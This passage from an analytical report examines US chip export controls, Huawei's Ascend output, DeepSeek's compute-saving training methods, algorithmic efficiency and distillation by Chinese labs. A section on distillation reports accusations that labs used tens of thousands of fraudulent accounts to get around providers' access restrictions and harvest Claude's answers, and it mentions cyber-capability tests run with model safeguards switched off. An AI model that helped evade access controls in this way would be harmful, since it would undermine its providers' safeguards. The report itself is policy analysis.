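For later years, Epoch AI calculated how many Ascends Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. It started with SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It added a tenth as much from XMC, a smaller company, and assumed that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also allowed for defects and a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's output in a similar way, using Nvidia's share of the world's HBM.

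The gap between the two companies is then:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM. Together, these give Nvidia a nearly 200-fold lead in total computing power. By 2028, its lead in HBM should shrink to 11-fold, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte should grow to about ninefold, so its total lead would still be about 100-fold.

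| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100e per year) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

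The smuggling scenario would require more than $40 billion of HBM in one year, which Epoch AI considers implausible. The scenarios for Chinese HBM leave out chips like the 950PR. Huawei's roadmap includes no more of these through 2029, but if the memory shortage continues, Huawei could easily change its plans, and its output would then be higher than the table shows.

Huawei also does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving models. By that measure, its output using only Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

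Performance per chip becomes the bigger problem as memory supply improves. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak 4-bit speed of the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 from 2024. Because the 970's transistors won't be much smaller, most of the improvement must come from putting more silicon into each package.

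After that, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first folded Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a better process. Yields make stacking large dies very difficult. If 70% of small phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks will too, but if only 12% of large dies work, the figure for stacks is about 1%. (A factory can improve on this by testing dies before it joins them.)

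### Software and networking

Huawei's Ascend chips are less useful than their peak speeds suggest. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is about 76% of the H100's, but its performance in DeepSeek's tests was 60% of the H100's, as McGuire notes. One reason is CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software. Developers describe it as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to help big customers move their training code to it.

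Serving models on Ascend chips is easier than training them, but still awkward. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) is a field study of Ascend chips running vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The Ascend version uses its own code for much of what vLLM does, and the study calls its match with the Nvidia version "partial and version-dependent".

Huawei is more competitive in networking. Nvidia's fastest network connects 72 chips, while Huawei's new SuperPoD connects 8,192. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because all 72 Nvidia chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time, while distant chips in a SuperPoD have to share links that may get congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how much this matters.

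By a rough calculation, a SuperPoD that held 30% of its peak 8-bit speed could complete the main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, in about a month and a half. The model uses 49 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, that run took about 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the SuperPoD more than 15 months at the same speed.

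There are therefore enough Chinese chips to train a model like V4, but the limited supply is a serious obstacle to training several much larger models at once. It is less certain whether thousands of Ascend chips can work together for weeks without failing.

### Which models trained on Chinese chips

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

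DeepSeek's switch to Huawei chips for V4 was less complete than news coverage suggested. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek "said it used" Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model. DeepSeek's report supports the narrower claim that it used both Nvidia and Ascend chips to test a method for overlapping communication with computation. The method made the model run 50% to 73% faster, and DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version of the code.

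Huawei had good reason to advertise its role, but it said only that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Huawei made a much broader claim about running V4, and the South China Morning Post quotes it as saying that its whole line of large Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to the model.

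| Model | Training chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| iFlytek Spark 3.5 (2024) | Chinese only | Reports cited by Blablová and Rahman |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Nvidia | Reuters, relayed by The Daily Star |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | Partly Ascend | Huawei's statement |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | Unclear, though it runs on Ascend | Huawei's and DeepSeek's statements |
| Latest Alibaba and ByteDance models | Nvidia, in Southeast Asia | Tan's account, described above |

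Spark 3.5 was reportedly the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Blablová and Rahman studied 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western chips.

Other developers are using Ascends for post-training, the shorter stage that turns a newly trained model into a useful assistant. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on an Ascend SuperPoD, updating all of their weights. But few developers seem to prefer Huawei's hardware. *Ball game’s over* (2026), from the Brookings think tank, lists Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the companies that would be delighted to have more American chips.

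### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Critics of the controls argue that they will eventually backfire, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump in 2025 to keep the Chinese market open, warning that American leadership in AI depended on it. ITIF, a US technology think tank, took the same position that year in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, which quoted Huang as saying of China, "We're very, very close."

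CSIS gives the best evidence for this view. Beijing had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, but they resisted because foreign ones were better. The risk of being cut off from foreign chips gave them their own reason to switch. Chinese toolmakers' share of the country's chip equipment market was 10% to 15% for years before the controls, then reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. CSIS thinks the gains were probably in equipment for older kinds of chips.

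Customers can also help Huawei improve CANN, the software for its Ascend chips. Each developer that switches to Ascend finds faults that Huawei can fix, which makes switching easier for the next one. Epoch AI considers this a realistic way for CANN to become competitive, though it estimates that CANN is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

Brookings adds that Beijing is willing to accept somewhat worse AI models today in exchange for world-class chips later. China did something similar with payment cards, keeping Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market while China UnionPay improved. Brookings also said in the same June commentary that American companies had no share left of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia's later H200 sales contradict this.

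The usual reply is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. Patel and colleagues say China seeks control of every layer of AI technology, from silicon upward. ITIF's own figures include state chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, years before the October 2022 controls. This answers only part of the argument. The early money bought limited results, partly because Chinese chipmakers lacked customers. In 2025, China met only about 30% of its own demand for chips, against a target of 70%.

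McGuire's stronger reply is that Huawei's problem is supply. SMIC is stuck at 7 nanometers because it can't get better equipment, and more orders won't change that. The price increases of 2026 support him, since Huawei can already sell more chips than it can make. Extra demand raises Huawei's profits and may pay for better factories in the 2030s, but it can't increase HBM production much next year. China's chip imports are therefore a greater threat to an approval-bound developer that needs a lead over the next three or four years. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029.

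But McGuire was probably wrong about Beijing's motives. He called its refusal of the H20 a negotiating tactic to get better chips. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing restricted that too, which fits the Brookings explanation better.

Both sides support controls on chipmaking equipment. ITIF says it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It objects to banning finished chips, arguing that this creates demand for Huawei's products without limiting Huawei's ability to make them.

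Better production data could settle some of the dispute, but market share figures can't, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips. CSIS cites a forecast that Chinese designers will have 50% of the home market for AI chips in 2026, and a Tom's Hardware article is headlined *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, but China could reach either share and still have a severe shortage of chips.

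The yearly output of chips whose processors and memory were both made in China would be a more useful measure. Epoch AI's forecast implies that output using Chinese HBM will grow about eightfold from 2026 to 2028, while Nvidia's output roughly quadruples. Growth at or below the forecast would support McGuire, while much faster growth would support the critics, especially if SMIC's yields rose and Chinese tools began to replace foreign ones on its most advanced production lines.

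Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of the growth the chip ban had caused. One test would be whether companies like ByteDance order fewer Ascends when H200s are available. But Beijing has reportedly made some import approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips, so the orders may reflect that requirement more than the companies' preferences.

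## Training with less compute: DeepSeek and after

A developer that can't get more chips can try to use the ones it has more efficiently. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024 by the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s and put the cost at under $6 million. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of the time, and many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. Newer models are far better than V3, but DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has enough detail to work out where the savings came from.

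### How DeepSeek-V3 used fewer chips

V3 is a *mixture of experts*. An ordinary ("dense") language model uses every weight to process every token. In most layers of V3, a small component called a router instead picks 8 of 256 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, to process each token. One extra expert processes every token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model the same size.

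That overstates the saving, because a dense model with 671 billion weights would probably be better than V3. A fairer comparison is with a dense model of the same quality. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that a mixture of experts needs about half the compute of an equally good dense model.

The design also has drawbacks. All 671 billion weights must be in memory even though most are unused for any given token, and DeepSeek had to spread the experts across many chips. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips holding them fall behind while the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by penalizing uneven loads during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied on adjusting the router after each training step to make it less likely to pick overloaded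 experts.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory V3 needs for attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text. As a language model generates text, it keeps a record of every earlier token so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new one. V3 compresses this record to 576 numbers per token in each layer, while a traditional design with V3's dimensions would store 32,768. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, the record of a 128,000-token conversation takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 512. Other developers had already shrunk the record in simpler ways, so the gain over a typical 2024 design was smaller, perhaps fourfold. The compression mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

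DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones for most of the training arithmetic. This halves the memory each number needs and in theory doubles the chip's speed. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so one very large number can cause large rounding errors in the others that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 was imprecise when adding up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek regularly moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip. In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit version's training loss (a measure of its prediction errors) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

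The H800's main limitation was its slow links to other chips. A mixture-of-experts model like V3 relies heavily on those links, since each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. Without special measures, V3's chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, has each chip compute on one batch of data while another is in transit, which hides most of the communication time. DeepSeek also limited each token to at most four servers, because the links between servers were less than a third as fast as the links inside them. It had to set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.

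V3 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first seems. The 2022 rule let China buy chips like the H800, which had full-speed processors but slow links between chips, and DeepSeek worked around the slow links by overlapping communication with computation. That technique can't make up for a slower processor, and the H20 that replaced the H800 has less than a sixth of the H800's processing power.

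### What the $5.6 million covers

A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

For each token, a model needs about two operations per active weight to make a prediction, and four more to work out how the weights should change. For V3 this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported that this main run took 2.664 million H800-hours, or 54 days on its 2,048 chips. Dividing the run's FLOP by the chip time gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 35% of the H800's peak 16-bit speed or 17% of its peak 8-bit speed. That speed looks ordinary, so the reported hours are believable. If DeepSeek had left many chips out of its count, the implied speed would look suspiciously high.

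Two shorter stages, one to let the model handle longer texts and one to make it a useful assistant, brought the total to 2.788 million GPU hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

DeepSeek stated plainly that this excludes its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, which can take a lot of compute. One of the 8-bit trials used a model about the size of DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active weights, and about a trillion tokens. Testing this one technique by training an 8-bit and a 16-bit version of the model would have taken around 8% as much compute as V3's main run.

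The $5.6 million also leaves out salaries, data collection and the cost of serving the finished model, and it is based on a hypothetical rent for the chips. Buying 2,048 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, excluding networking and a building to house them. Estimates of the whole project's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

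For assessing export controls, the GPU-hours are more informative than the dollar cost. A developer with only 2,048 H800s could have completed V3's final run, but would have had no chips left for customers or for the experiments that made the run succeed.

### R1, the reasoning model

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the company started with V3's base model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions. The model wrote many attempts at each problem, and training strengthened whatever led to correct answers. During this training, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of a hard American school mathematics contest. Further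 stages made the final R1's answers easier to read and improved its performance on ordinary tasks.

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 in material published with its paper in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The final training took 80 hours on 512 H800s, according to the Reuters report in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost only about $82,000, so the rest presumably went on R1-Zero and preparing data.

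The controls can still constrain developers who use this method, even though it greatly improves reasoning for 5% more compute. It needs a strong base model, and Guo and colleagues list sufficient computing resources among its main requirements. It also shifts compute from training to use, because a model that writes thousands of tokens before each answer takes far more compute to serve. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though at a substantially higher cost per answer. A developer short of chips might therefore be able to build a good reasoning model but have trouble offering it to many customers.

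### How DeepSeek got its chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls. In the *Nature* material, DeepSeek acknowledged owning A100s and using them on a smaller model to prepare for R1. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that it delivered the later H800s before restrictions took effect, which must refer to the October 2023 rule. The chips used for V3 and R1 were therefore bought legally.

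In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek also had access to "large volumes" of H100s that it obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both statements could be true if DeepSeek trained its published models on H800s and used H100s for something else.

In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the rest were H20s, the total was equivalent to about 24,000 H100s. If SemiAnalysis's outside estimate is roughly right, V3's main training run used only about 4% of the chips.

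DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024, well before V3, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Two years later, he told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

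### DeepSeek's models in 2026

R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all kept V3's basic design. V4, released as a preview in April 2026, was DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. A general release followed, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists as version 0813.

The same rule of thumb gives the size of the main training runs:

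| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Training tokens | Main run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The compute for DeepSeek's biggest training run therefore roughly tripled in 16 months. At V3's speed per chip, V4-Pro's run would take 7.9 million H800-hours. That would cost nearly $16 million in rent or keep the original 2,048 chips busy for more than five months. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has been growing 4.1-fold a year, or about 6.6-fold in 16 months. DeepSeek's compute grew by less than half that factor, although the table leaves out post-training, which probably grew faster. Slower growth is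 what one would expect of a company with a limited supply of chips, but DeepSeek could also have chosen to spend more of its compute on experiments and customers.

V4-Flash is the better example of efficiency. Its base model used at most about three-quarters of V3's training compute but beat V3.2's base model on 17 of the 24 benchmarks reported in *DeepSeek-V4*. It did worse on some tests, including one for coding and one for mathematics, and DeepSeek ran the comparison itself. Flash also uses about a third as many active weights, so it is much cheaper to serve.

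V4 saves even more on long conversations. V3's attention record is compact but still grows with every token. In some layers, V4 merges the records of every 4 tokens into one and uses only the most relevant merged records. In other layers, it merges the records of every 128 tokens. In a conversation of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for the record. The memory savings are especially useful in China, where a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is limiting Huawei's output.

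None of this has removed DeepSeek's need for chips. The company reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the report of Ascend training to STAR Market Daily, which cited industry sources. On December 1, DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips, according to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. A developer that could keep up through better algorithms alone would have much less reason to do this work.

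### Who gains from better algorithms

Suppose it takes 10^26 FLOP to train a model with some dangerous ability, such as planning a serious cyberattack without help. Developer A has that much compute, but its rival B has only 10^25 FLOP. If someone then publishes methods that make training ten times as efficient, B can train such a model too. But A can use the same methods to do with 10^26 FLOP what used to take 10^27, so it can train a considerably stronger model.

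*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names two effects of greater compute efficiency. Under the *access effect*, more developers can reach a given level of performance because it takes less compute. Under the *performance effect*, every developer gets more from the compute it already has. In the paper's example of three developers of different sizes, the largest reaches "Capability X" first. The middle one reaches it after further efficiency improvements, but by then the largest has moved well beyond it.

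In this model, a dangerous ability first appears at the developer with the most compute. If that developer needs approval, the reviewers may discover the danger before any rival can reproduce the ability, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. The amount of time depends on how fast algorithms improve.

The performance effect only protects A if A has access to the new methods. DeepSeek has published detailed reports and some of its code, which American developers can easily use on many more chips. If Chinese developers started keeping their methods secret, B could be more efficient than A for a while, and A's advantage in chips would matter less. American companies publish much less about their methods than DeepSeek does, so A could also be more efficient than B.

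The access effect would matter much more than the performance effect if extra compute stopped making models better. A could no longer use its extra compute to stay ahead, and B would catch up as training required less compute. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) made roughly this case for selling more chips to China. It argued in February that scaling seemed to have hit a wall, and pointed out that DeepSeek and Alibaba had built highly capable models despite the controls. The logic is reasonable, but the much stronger models released over the rest of 2026 contradict the premise.

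### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If training a model to the same performance now takes a tenth of the FLOP, efficiency has risen tenfold.

The best-known estimate is by Ho and colleagues in 2024. They compared hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months, a 2.83-fold efficiency gain each year. Their total for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold, which implies a slightly slower average of about 2.5-fold a year. A later analysis, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, argued that correcting for bias might reduce the total about tenfold, which would lower the average to roughly 2-fold a year.

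Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small language models with and without improvements such as newer ways of normalizing data inside the network or adjusting its weights. Most of these saved less than half of the compute, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together suggested a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the model that combined them achieved only 7.9-fold. Even after adding estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, they got a total gain of less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

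They think most of the missing gain came from methods that help more at larger scale. The main one was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older type of network called an LSTM. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a low standard of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated an advantage of 352-fold at about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

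If progress works this way, a developer with more compute also gains more from a new method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year as compute grows 4.1-fold a year. By my arithmetic, that is about 2.2 times for each tenfold increase in compute. If the next big invention resembled the Transformer, a developer with ten times its rival's compute would therefore have an effective advantage of about 22-fold.

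Chip limits could also slow the discovery of new methods. An idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment, so a developer with few chips might abandon it. The developer could still copy what others publish, but would depend on them for the biggest advances.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this further. The usual model multiplies the two inputs:

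capability = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

In the extreme alternative the paper considers, better algorithms raise capability only while the developer has enough compute to take advantage of them. Further gains then require more chips, even if AI systems automate AI research. The paper treats the evidence that progress has favored large scale as conclusive, which seems too strong. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had only 29 million weights, and their results depend on extrapolating far beyond that size.

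The study stops at inventions from 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and most recent work on training data. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. A modern mixture of experts seems to improve every year as compute grows when it is compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over a dense Transformer stays at twofold, which amounts to no progress. The historical rates are therefore a rough guide to what a developer can expect now.

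The need for scale also limits DeepSeek less than it limits small developers. V3's main run was already about 250 times the size of the 2023 runs in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, so DeepSeek is large enough to benefit from methods like the Transformer, unlike a university or a criminal group with a few dozen chips.

### What efficiency does to a lead

To see how this affects an approval-bound developer, suppose that B has a tenth of A's compute, that both use the same algorithms, and that capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency. The time B needs to reach A's present level is:

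years = ln 10 ÷ ln (yearly growth in B's compute × yearly growth in efficiency)

| Yearly efficiency gain | B's compute stays the same | B's compute grows 2.25-fold a year (DeepSeek's rate from V3 to V4-Pro) | B's compute grows 4.1-fold a year (notable models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 34 months | 20 months |
| 2.1-fold | 37 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 2.83-fold | 27 months | 15 months | 11 months |

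Even if the controls stopped B from getting any more compute, it would reach A's present level in two to three years, but only because algorithms keep improving. Once somebody publishes the weights of a model that capable, as DeepSeek does with its own models, other groups don't have to train one themselves.

A's lead over B holds up better, but algorithmic efficiency shortens it. Limiting B to DeepSeek's growth instead of the industry's adds 14 months to the lag if algorithms don't improve, about five months if they improve 2.1-fold a year, and less than four at 2.83-fold. The performance effect keeps A ahead in capability, but B needs less time to close any given gap, which leaves less time for an approval process.

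The benefit of slowing B's compute growth accumulates. If A's compute grows 4.1-fold a year and B's only 2.25-fold, A's tenfold advantage becomes 18-fold after one year and 33-fold after two. If algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year, B's lag rises from 18 months to 22 after one year and 27 after two. The lag grows this way only if the controls keep working, and smuggling, renting and Chinese chips all push B's growth back up.

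These lags are much longer than DeepSeek's own estimate that V4-Pro trailed the best models by three to six months. On the same assumptions, a lag that short implies that the leaders used only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much compute. DeepSeek may have understated the lag, or the American models it chose for comparison may have used less compute than people assume. DeepSeek may also have had help that the calculation leaves out, such as learning from the outputs of stronger models.

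Efficiency gains therefore most weaken the claim that chip controls can keep a fixed dangerous capability out of rivals' reach. Controls can delay it, perhaps by a few years, and a government that relies on them has to use that time to prepare defenses. The claim that controls can keep rivals behind a moving frontier still holds, as long as more compute keeps producing better models and the leader can use its rivals' best methods. Even a one-year lead would be plenty for a developer waiting on a three-month review, provided the calculated lead also exists in practice.

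## Gaining capability by copying from stronger models

Chinese developers may be closer to the frontier than their chips alone would allow, because they can also learn from stronger models. A developer can train its model on the outputs of another company's model, build on published weights, or steal private ones. All three save much of the computing power that went into the original model. But serving millions of customers and training a better successor still take a lot of chips.

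### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher"). Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do something similar through the teacher's public interface, by asking it many questions and training the student on the answers. The rival can also have the teacher grade the student's work or write practice problems.

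DeepSeek's experiments show how much this can save. Guo, Yang and colleagues took a 32-billion-weight model that Alibaba had published and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's own R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the school mathematics contest mentioned above, compared with R1's 79.8%. When they instead trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, as R1 had been, without R1's examples, it scored only 47%.

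This case was favorable for copying because DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning and because answers to mathematics problems are easy to check. An outsider often sees only the teacher model's final answers.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

When R1 came out in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The memo also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. Google reported similar attempts to copy its Gemini models that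 month.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In June, it told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had run a bigger campaign, according to Lawfare. It made more accusations in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). By then it was blaming seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

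| Accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba (April 22 to June 5) | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba (May to July) | Over 151 million |

(The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.)

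DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the Global Times article, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, but Tian's point doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

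Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these labs and supports export controls. But OpenAI and Google have described the same practice, so large-scale copying likely took place, though how much the copiers gained is much less certain.

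### How much the copying helped

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the benefit, because a few well-chosen examples of a difficult skill may help more than millions of ordinary ones. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about a thousandth of Alibaba's 151 million, but they were nearly a fifth as many as the examples Guo and colleagues used to greatly improve a small model.

Anthropic is only partly right in arguing that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, and that chip controls therefore limit distillation too. The teacher model generates its answers on chips that the copier doesn't own, and training on those answers takes little compute. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb used above for DeepSeek's models, training a model the size of V4-Pro on them would take about 9 × 10^22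 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used in V4-Pro's main training run.

The copier's larger expense is the base model, because a weak student model can't learn everything from a strong teacher model's answers. Anthropic's argument is also stronger when the copier takes practice problems instead of answers, because the student model must then attempt them a huge number of times. Chip controls therefore limit the quality of the student model the copier can build more than the number of answers it can collect.

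There is little direct evidence of how much the limits of copying cause the accused developers' models to fall short of Claude. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure what a copying campaign adds. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distilled products could appear to match the originals on "select benchmarks", according to ASIS International. Matching a model on a few tests is easier than matching it on all the work customers do.

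*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) took full control in about 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

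If K3 learned a lot from Claude, it still ended up well behind the best models at hacking. But hacking may be unusually hard to copy, because Claude refuses many such requests and a model can't learn from answers it never gets. K3's shortage of training compute could also explain part of the gap. The testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

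### Openly released weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the developer's permission and change it. A company that starts from one skips the main training run. It can then adapt the model for its customers, or distill a stronger model into it, as Guo and colleagues did with Alibaba's open-weight models.

The hardware needed to run a large open model is modest for a company but not for a hobbyist. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, just holding them in memory takes 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those chips would cost about $70 an hour at the $2 per chip that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. A cluster of this size is far below the threshold at which the November 2026 rule restricts renting to Chinese companies. Serving millions of customers, however, takes many thousands of chips.

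Gomes points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that being able to run someone else's model doesn't give a country the capacity to train one. The country depends on the developer for the next version, and the developer can stop publishing its models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict future releases by Chinese companies, which now lead in open-weight models.

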